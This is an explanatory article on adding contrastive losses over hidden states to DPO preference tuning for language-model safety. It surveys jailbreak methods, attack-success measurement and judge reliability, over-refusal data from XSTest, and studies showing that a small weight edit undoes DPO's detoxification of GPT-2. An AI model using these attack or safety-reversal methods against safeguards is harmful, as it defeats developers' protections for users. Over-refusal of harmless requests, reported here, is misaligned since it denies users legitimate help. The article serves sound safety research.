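# Contrastive losses on hidden states alongside preference tuning for language-model safety

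## Background: hidden states, preference tuning and contrastive losses

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several stages of training. In preference tuning, one of the later stages, the data pair a better response with a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. For safety, the better response is often a refusal and the worse one a harmful answer. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in preference tuning. Since about 2024, researchers have also trained hidden states, the vectors a model computes on the way to those probabilities, using losses that push apart the vectors associated with safe and unsafe behaviour. These losses draw on contrastive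 losses, which were developed earlier in image recognition.

There are three views on adding a contrastive loss on hidden states to preference tuning. The first is that preference tuning leaves the processing behind unsafe answers in place, so something must also act on the hidden states; Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite earlier findings that deleting a few thousand neurons can stop a model from refusing. The second is that preference tuning done well already separates safe from unsafe, an optimistic view expressed in the title of Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*. The third is that the distance between hidden states is a poor guide to how safely a model behaves.

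### From a prompt to a probability

Take the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a program. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt comes to about eight of them, leaving aside the markers that chat models put around a user's turn. Each token has a vector, its embedding, and the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the computation as

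$$h_0 = \mathrm{Emb}(\text{tokens}), \qquad h_l = h_{l-1} + T_l(h_{l-1}),$$

where $T_l$ is whatever layer $l$ computes. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes the sum upward.

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the eight-token prompt produces 256 hidden states. To choose the next token, the model directly uses only the top-layer vector at the last position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get one score for each of roughly 128,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The matrix is the readout of the last layer, and the readout of a lower hidden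 state is all the layers above it plus the matrix.

In these models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The hidden state at "kill" therefore cannot reflect that the target is a Python process, since those words come afterwards, but the hidden state at the question mark can. "The hidden state of a prompt" commonly means the vector at the prompt's last token, at some chosen layer, because that position is the first with access to the whole request and the model generates the first word of the response from it.

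The tokens of a response also have hidden states. Once the model has produced "Sorry", that token goes through all 32 layers too, and its vectors depend on the prompt and on the response having begun with "Sorry". Two responses to the same prompt have the same vectors for the prompt tokens, and their vectors differ from the first token where the responses differ. Simko and colleagues write $h_l(x,y)$ for the hidden states of a prompt $x$ together with a response $y$, and they call a pair harmful only if it breaks the developer's rules and $y$ is a correct and informative response to $x$.

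### Preference tuning and the DPO loss

The older method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

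*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces how the loss follows from the older recipe. Suppose the aim is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a price $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

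where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The usual statistical model of preferences puts the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, because it depends on the prompt alone, so the subtraction removes it. That is fortunate, since nobody could compute $Z(x)$: it is a sum over all possible responses. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of what remains:

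$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. Each logarithm is a log-ratio that measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

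Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. (DPO papers often call this figure the reward margin, which is unrelated to the margin of a contrastive loss.) Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so the loss on this pair has fallen by about a third.

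Each gradient step changes the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of $y_c$ and lower that of $y_r$. The gradient is scaled by a factor that shrinks as the difference between the log-ratios grows. In the example, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller difference gives the same loss. A difference of 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ gives a loss of 0.474, as does a difference of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

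For safety, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe $y_c$ as a response that declines and $y_r$ as one with the harmful content. Alami and colleagues pair safe responses with less safe ones and compare DPO with variants such as IPO, KTO and NCA. These variants change the function applied to the log-ratios or the format of the data, but they all still compute the loss from response probabilities.

### Contrastive losses

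A contrastive loss scores the positions of vectors. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, set out to train a network that places similar images close together and dissimilar ones apart, given nothing but a label for each pair of images. If the network puts the two images of a pair at distance $D$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m-D)^2,$$

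with $Y=0$ for a similar pair and $Y=1$ for a dissimilar one. Similar pairs incur a loss at any distance above zero. Dissimilar pairs incur one only within the margin $m$: if $m = 1$, a pair 0.4 apart costs 0.18 and a pair 1.2 apart costs nothing. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to springs, one kind that only attracts, and another that repels until its ends are $m$ apart and then goes slack. The repelling term is essential. With attraction alone, the network could bring the loss to zero by sending every image to the same point, a failure known as collapse.

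In one of their experiments, they took handwritten 4s and 9s and added copies shifted sideways by three or six pixels in either direction. When only images with nearly matching pixels counted as similar, the learned map split into five clusters, one for each position. When they added pairs that marked shifted copies as similar, the map no longer separated images by position and placed the copies of each digit close together. The labels used in a contrastive loss therefore determine how it organises the vectors, including when those labels are "safe" and "unsafe".

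The triplet loss became popular through face recognition. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, compare three photographs at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of somebody else. In general form, with $d$ for distance,

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

If the positive is 0.8 from the anchor and the negative is 1.0 from it, with a margin of 0.5, the loss is $0.8 - 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.3$. The negative is farther away than the positive, but only by 0.2 instead of the required 0.5. Training can bring the loss to zero by moving the negative out to 1.3, moving the positive in to 0.5, or moving both by smaller amounts. The loss also depends on the distance measure. *FaceNet* uses squared distances, which would give the same triplet a loss of 0.14.

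Schroff and colleagues preferred the triplet loss to a loss on pairs because a pair loss draws all photographs of a person towards one point, while the triplet loss requires only that they lie closer to each other than to photographs of anyone else. Most triplets satisfy this condition early in training and then contribute nothing, so the method must also specify how to choose triplets. Picking the hardest negatives from the start could collapse the map to a single point. They therefore picked "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than the positive but still inside the margin, like the one in the example. Simko and colleagues trace the triplet loss from faces to text embeddings and then adapt it to language-model safety.

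*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, which replaces the margin with the task of identifying the one positive among $N$ samples. A softmax over similarity scores gives each sample a probability, and the loss is the negative log of the positive's probability. In the form now common, set out in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, divided by a temperature, a constant that controls how sharply the softmax concentrates probability on the top score.

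DPO is also contrastive in this sense. With a single negative, InfoNCE reduces to $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between two scores, which is the form of the DPO loss. The scores in InfoNCE are similarities between vectors, while those in DPO are log-ratios of response probabilities. Hidden states affect the DPO loss only through the readout.

### Jailbreaks, judges and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. Attackers can also search automatically for jailbreaks, such as a string of odd tokens appended to the request. An attacker who has the model's weights can optimise the input embeddings directly, and these need not correspond to any text.

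The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as the share of test cases in which the model exhibits the harmful behaviour, and a judge, usually another language model, decides each case. HarmBench is a collection of 510 such behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, with a classifier that returns yes or no. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that asks how useful the answer would be to the attacker:

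$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375$. Studies that need a binary result commonly count scores above 0.5 as successes, so this answer would not count as one.

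HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT can give very different success rates for the same attack. Simko and colleagues attacked the embeddings of a Llama 3 8B model that they had trained with a triplet loss. Across 41 behaviours, the attack succeeded on 27 (65.85%) according to HarmBench's classifier and on 5 (12.20%) according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues suspect that the HarmBench classifier relies on the opening words of a response even when the rest is nonsense. This would matter for hidden-state training because they want a model that "breaks" on harmful prompts, and a broken model is likely to produce a compliant opening followed by gibberish.

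Comparison with human ratings does not settle which judge to trust. On 1,361 responses that people had rated, Souly and colleagues found that both judges were off by little more than 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a plain search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its 6,642 human-labelled responses all came from attacks, and StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged every one as harmful. The human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases and found the other 5,205 harmless (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round), even though they were supposed to count compliance as harmful when the information was wrong. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average. The two studies are compatible, because a judge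 may be accurate over a mixed set and still err often on the strange outputs that attacks produce. An attack that samples thousands of responses will collect those errors. Because the second study left out every response that StrongREJECT's classifier had rated safe, it cannot show how much harm that judge misses.

The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. They also scored translation attacks on three models with two judges. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge was a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when it was a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.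 Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities accurately. Few figures from separate papers on hidden-state training meet that condition, so comparisons within one paper, with the same judge and number of attempts, are stronger evidence.

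A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2 models did not fully comply with any of the unsafe prompts, but they also refused the safe ones more than any other model in the test. One Mistral model answered nearly all the safe prompts and most of the unsafe ones, and a system prompt urging caution made it refuse more of both.

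## What a preference loss and a hidden-state loss can each see

During training, a pair's DPO loss changes only through the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Two models that give the same probabilities for every training pair therefore have the same DPO loss, even if one keeps the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests in distinct regions and the other mixes them together. Similarly, if a loss is computed only from hidden states, two models with the same vectors at the scored layers have the same loss, even if their later layers turn those vectors into different outputs.

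### How much equal outputs leave open

It is easy to build two models that give the same probabilities but have different hidden states. Starting with one model, we can make the second by doubling the first coordinate of each vector that enters the last layer's readout and halving the matching column of the readout matrix. Each score is a sum of products, so the scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But the distances between the vectors change, which changes the value of any contrastive loss that uses those distances.

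*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers two models of the same width that give identical probabilities to every token after every possible input. It shows that if their vectors use all the available dimensions, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's. Such a map can stretch and shear the vectors but cannot merge two groups separated by a flat boundary, so if a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless vectors in one model, one does in the other too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to models of different widths and shows that any part of a vector at right angles to the directions the readout uses does not affect the output.

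The guarantee fails when the outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have output distributions that are arbitrarily close by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, while no linear map relates their vectors. In their construction, each input's vector lies near the readout vector of the token that should come next, so inputs with the same next token form a cluster. Both models have the same clusters but arrange them differently. As the readout vectors grow longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the same tokens, and the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero while the arrangements stay different.

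This result concerns which models can exist, but training may rarely find the extreme cases. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers with similar accuracy and dissimilar vectors, but on synthetic data wider networks were more alike. DPO constrains the outputs far less than either theorem assumes, because its loss covers only the responses in the training pairs.

### Scoring hidden states and changing them

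None of this means that DPO leaves hidden states alone. Let $h$ be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts a response token $y$, and let $W_v$ be the row of the readout matrix for token $v$. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial h} = W_y - \sum_v \pi(v)\, W_v .$$

For a token of the chosen response, a training step moves the hidden state $h$ towards that token's readout vector and away from the average of all readout vectors, weighted by their tokens' current probabilities. For a token of the rejected response, the directions are reversed. The gradient passes back through every layer by the chain rule, and in *Direct Preference Optimization* it covers all the model's parameters. All prompts share these parameters, so the step also shifts the hidden states of prompts outside the data.

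Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, describe DPO as "blind to the latent geometry". This is accurate in that the DPO loss does not score the geometry, but training with DPO can still affect it. The same paper reproduces earlier measurements in which safety tuning, including DPO, widened the gap between safe and unsafe prompts.

### An example in two dimensions

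Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and the readout is the vector $(1, 0)$, so a state's score is its first coordinate. Suppose also that this score is the log-odds that the model answers a request instead of refusing it, so $\sigma(\text{score})$ is the probability of an answer. A harmful request has the state $(1, 0)$ and a harmless one has $(2, 0)$. The model answers the harmful request with probability 0.73 and the harmless one with probability 0.88.

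With a margin of 3, the loss of Hadsell and colleagues for dissimilar pairs is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3-1)^2 = 2$, because the states are 1 apart. Moving the harmful state to $(1, 5)$ puts it about 5.1 from the harmless one and brings the loss to zero. Its first coordinate is still 1, so the model still answers the harmful request with probability 0.73. The loss also falls to zero if the harmful state moves to $(-1, 0)$, which lowers the probability of an answer to 0.27, or to $(5, 0)$, which raises it to 0.99.

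Gradient descent would push the harmful state left, towards $(-1, 0)$, because that is directly away from the harmless state. This makes a harmful answer less likely only because of where the two states happen to start. If the harmless state had been at $(0, 0)$, the same loss would have pushed the harmful state right and made a harmful answer more likely.

For the preference loss, the refusal is the chosen response and the answer is the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the readout changes to $(-3, 0)$ while both hidden states stay where they started, the harmful request scores $-3$ and the model answers it about 5% of the time. The difference between the log-ratios is then 4, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for one-token responses in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. With every hidden state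 frozen, training the readout alone drives the loss to zero if some readout can rank all the training pairs correctly.

But the new readout also gives the harmless request a score of $-6$, so the model refuses it almost every time. No other readout vector would fix this, because the harmless state is exactly twice the harmful one and therefore always gets twice its score, with the same sign. Once separation has moved the harmful state to $(1, 5)$, the readout $(1, -1)$ gives it a score of $-4$ and leaves the harmless request at 2. The model then answers the harmful request 2% of the time and still answers the harmless one 88% of the time. Separation alone did not change the output, but it allowed a readout to give the two requests scores with opposite signs.

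That is a good argument for combining the two losses, but it does not show that the combination is necessary. If the layers below can change too, DPO can move the harmful state itself. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to that state is initially $(0.05, 0)$, so a training step lowers the first coordinate and does not change the second. A harmful state at $(-3, 0)$ would lead to refusal with the original readout, and the harmless request would be unaffected as long as its own state did not move.

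### Directions that the readout barely uses

The layers above a middle layer may use the second coordinate. If the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the state $(1, 5)$ becomes $(-4, 5)$ and the model nearly always refuses. If it instead adds the second coordinate to the first, the state becomes $(6, 5)$ and the model nearly always answers. A separation loss at the middle layer has the same value in both cases.

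Real models use directions that the final matrix almost ignores. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, took the 5% of directions in Llama 2 models with the least influence on the final scores and removed them at various layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing them after an early layer made predictions clearly worse. The model mainly uses these directions in the vector of the marker that opens the text, where they let attention heads attend harmlessly when there is no useful information to retrieve. When Cancedda kept them and removed a quarter of the other directions after layer 12, the average prediction loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. A hidden-state loss at a middle layer can therefore change the output a great deal by moving vectors in directions that seem to have little direct influence on the final scores.

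Transformers, however, rescale a vector to a standard size just before the final matrix, so adding length in an unused direction shrinks the other components. If the example model scaled each state to length 1, the state $(1, 5)$ would have a score of about 0.2 instead of 1, and the probability of a harmful answer would drop from 0.73 to 0.55. Rescaling alone cannot lower this probability below one half. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) documents this mechanism in trained models. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, roughly the last dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the scores. Certain neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which lowers the model's confidence but rarely changes which token it ranks first.

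### Ranked pairs and class labels

The two kinds of loss also use different comparisons. Both responses in a DPO pair must share a prompt, or the term $Z(x)$ would not cancel, so DPO never compares a refusal of one request with an answer to another. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt therefore changes no preference. Pairs influence each other only through the parameters they share.

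A hidden-state loss usually needs only a class label for each example. Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmless examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and 10,000 harmful examples from two collections of unsafe prompts and responses. The harmful examples did not need harmless counterparts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also delete the user's harmful request from some examples, keeping only the harmful response. Otherwise, a model that already refuses well might process the example as something to refuse, and the training needs the hidden states that accompany actual harmful output. DPO could not use such an example because it has no second response to rank against the first.

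A hidden-state loss can use class labels to score relations between examples, but not all do. Circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues' method, compares each example's vector with the one the original model produced for it. The loss is lower when harmless vectors stay where they were and harmful vectors move away from where they were. Simko and colleagues point out that this doesn't push harmful vectors away from harmless ones or gather the harmful ones together, while their triplet loss does both. A circuit-breaking loss can therefore be low even when the new harmful vectors are scattered among the harmless ones.

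Razin and colleagues' study of reward models gives some evidence that hidden states generalise better across wordings. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same ranked pairs and logistic loss. One multiplied the hidden state of the whole response by a learned vector to compute the reward, and the other used DPO's log-ratio. In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the four chosen responses agreed while the four rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the hidden-state reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio reward was right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the log-ratio reward's ranking of the paraphrased responses.

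The softmax helps explain the reversal. Probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower that of another that would have fitted the same place. Tokens don't compete this way in a reward computed from hidden states, so the rewards for two phrasings with similar vectors rise together. After training on general chat, the hidden-state reward did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but the log-ratio reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. The experiment used no contrastive loss or class labels, so it supports reading a judgement from hidden states but doesn't show that pushing those states apart makes a model safer.

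The two losses also differ in which tokens and layers they use. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the response tokens and none of the prompt tokens. If a rejected response becomes a twentieth as likely, the loss is the same whether every token became slightly less likely or only the first token's probability fell. With a hidden-state loss, the researcher chooses the positions and layers. Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 8B. When they gave the trained model the opening of a harmful answer, its hidden states began to diverge sharply from the original model's at layer 10 while it was still processing the supplied text.

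### Responses that nobody sampled

A preference pair contains only two of a practically unlimited number of possible responses. The DPO loss depends on the difference between their log-ratios and sets no lower limit on either. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of $+2$ and $-3$ gave a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ give the same loss. Suppose the chosen response started with probability 0.5, the rejected one with 0.3, and all others together with 0.2. With the second set of log-ratios, the chosen response ends at 0.18 and the rejected one below 0.001. The other responses now share about 0.82, and the loss does not measure whether they are safe.

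Researchers have often observed DPO driving the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response towards zero, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes this as a tendency of the method. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses declined steadily during training, and partly blamed the form of the loss. According to the analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability can move to a response that was already likely before DPO began.

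The effect can undo safety training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, ranked refusals above answers, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of these requests, so the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and training a model to prefer one refusal over another made it less likely to refuse at all.

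In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained OLMo 1B, another small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" became more likely. This happened because the training step moves the hidden state along the difference between the two words' readout vectors. What the words share, such as being negative answers, largely cancels out in that difference, and any token that aligns with the remainder becomes more likely.

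For longer responses, hidden states help to determine how severe the effect is. Razin and colleagues derive a score for each pair,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{c},\ \sum_k h_k^{r} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{c} \Big\|^2 ,$$

where $h_k^{c}$ and $h_k^{r}$ are the last-layer vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The score is high when the two sums point the same way. On subsets of a general preference dataset, higher scores went with larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. A simpler measure, the inner product of the two responses' final vectors, did not predict the falls. So the DPO loss does not score hidden states, yet their arrangement affects where a DPO step sends the probability.

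The remedy in that study required no hidden-state loss. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. DPO also raised it with an existing set of human-labelled responses from varied models. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. The danger is greatest when the two responses in a pair are of the same kind, and choosing pairs well can avoid much of it.

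A preference loss can also be low when the model never writes the chosen response. In their reward-model study, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer correct solutions to a graph puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's log-ratios ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but it produced no correct routes. By the same logic, a model may not refuse even when its log-ratios strongly favour a refusal.

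Hidden-state training is instead based on the premise that harmful responses share features in their hidden states, so moving the states of sampled responses will also move those of responses outside the data. Zou and colleagues tested how well this generalizes by training separate models on six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests from its own category well, and its resistance to other categories depended largely on how close they were to the training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Class labels therefore help training generalize beyond the sampled wordings, but the data still needs to cover the kinds of harm that matter.

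### What class labels leave out

A class label contains no information about the quality of a response. Consider two replies to "How do I kill a Python process?", one with the right command and one with a command that does nothing. Both are harmless, so a loss that uses only the label treats them alike. These methods usually protect quality by keeping the model close to the original on harmless examples. Zou and colleagues penalise any change in the hidden states on these examples, and Simko and colleagues also penalise changes in the output probabilities. Both terms preserve the original model's mistakes along with its correct answers. A preference pair can rank the right command above the wrong one, provided the person or model ranking them correctly identifies which one works.

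The circuit-breaking loss also doesn't select for a clear refusal. It trains the vector for a harmful example to be at right angles to its old position, and it is zero at any angle of 90 degrees or more. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an enormous range of vectors meets that condition. Zou and colleagues accept incoherent text as an outcome. To preserve Llama 3's existing refusals, they add examples of refusals to the data whose hidden states must not move. When they left those examples out, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability. With DPO, a developer can supply a well-written refusal as the chosen response.

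The labels may also coincide with a difference other than harm. If all the harmless examples are everyday conversations and many of the harmful ones are elaborate jailbreaks, a model can separate the two sets by style and achieve the same loss as one that separates them by harm. Similarly, the networks of Hadsell and colleagues grouped digits by position or by shape depending on the pairs they received. Khanna and colleagues drew their safe, unsafe and jailbreak examples from three different datasets, which they list as a limitation of their method. One precaution is to include harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, as Zou and colleagues did by adding XSTest to their harmless data.

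Preference pairs are less prone to confusion over topic because both responses answer the same prompt, but the responses can still differ in ways that have little to do with safety. For example, refusals tend to be short and to open with the same few words, and the paraphrasing experiment showed that a log-ratio can depend closely on exact wording. The table compares the two losses, each without additional terms.

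| | Preference loss, such as DPO | Contrastive loss on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | How far training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of two responses to one prompt | Distances or angles between vectors at selected layers and tokens |
| Does not score | Hidden states, comparisons across prompts, the probability of any third response | The text produced, its correctness and helpfulness, the fluency of a refusal |
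| Can still change | Hidden states at every layer, through the gradient | Output probabilities, through the layers above |
| Data needed | A ranked pair of responses for each prompt | Examples labelled harmful or harmless, with no need for shared prompts |
| Likely shortcut | Typical wording or length of refusals | Topic, style or source of the two sets |

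## The case that preference tuning leaves unsafe processing in place

A DPO step can change hidden states at every layer, but the loss falls whenever the model favors the preferred response more strongly over the rejected one, however the hidden states change. The case for adding a hidden-state loss starts from this fact. In its strongest form, it holds that pretraining builds components that write harmful text and that preference tuning hardly changes them. On this view, tuning instead adds a small diversion that keeps hidden states away from those components when a request resembles the training data. The states that produce harmful text stay reachable, so an oddly worded prompt, an edit to a few weights or a little more training will bring the harmful text back if it gets past the diversion.

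Researchers have looked for two effects that should appear if preference tuning diverts the model around unsafe processing instead of removing it. The harmful components should survive tuning almost unchanged, and a successful jailbreak should look, inside the model, like a request that did not trigger the diversion.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

The best-known evidence is from early 2024 and concerns GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the model before and after they trained it with DPO to write less toxic text. They focused on the multi-layer perceptron in each layer, whose output is a sum over its neurons:

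$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state that enters the perceptron. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which the neuron adds to the hidden state in proportion to that response. The function $g$ passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most of the negative ones into numbers just below zero.

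Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons behind toxic text in GPT-2. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, to recognise toxic online comments from the model's last-layer hidden states, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting a single one from the last-layer states lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

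In each DPO training pair, the chosen response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected one was a continuation that the researchers had steered towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, yet every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. Instead, the hidden states that reached the toxic neurons had all shifted in roughly the same direction, to a region where those neurons respond weakly.

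The shift came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. On any given token, most neurons have activations slightly below zero. DPO had moved these neurons' value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying by the negative activations reversed these changes, so together they produced the shift.

Lee and colleagues then undid the training by multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This shows that the toxic neurons still worked. Multiplying a key vector by ten does not change the sign of $x \cdot k_i$, so, biases aside, the neuron responds positively to the same hidden states as before, only more strongly. DPO must therefore have weakened these responses without eliminating them, and the edit amplified what was left. The experiment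 is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because an attacker would need access to the weights to make this edit, and it does not test whether a prompt could have the same effect. GPT-2 is also not a chat model that refuses requests, and swearing is a different problem from giving dangerous instructions.

A follow-up study, which shares an author with the first, found that the toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each untuned model, they then changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activations to their average values after DPO. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, about 24% of the reduction from DPO, which had lowered it to 0.210. In Llama, it produced about 3% of DPO's reduction.

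The rest of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts in neurons of all kinds. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons added less in the toxic direction and the others added more, so the drop is the net result of many opposing shifts. Some of the neurons that helped reduce toxicity have value vectors that point away from it, and DPO made them activate more strongly. When the researchers copied over the shifts of all the neurons that had come to add less toxicity, toxicity scores fell below DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to DPO's in Gemma and Llama. This test omits the neurons that pushed the other way, so it should reduce toxicity somewhat more than DPO does.

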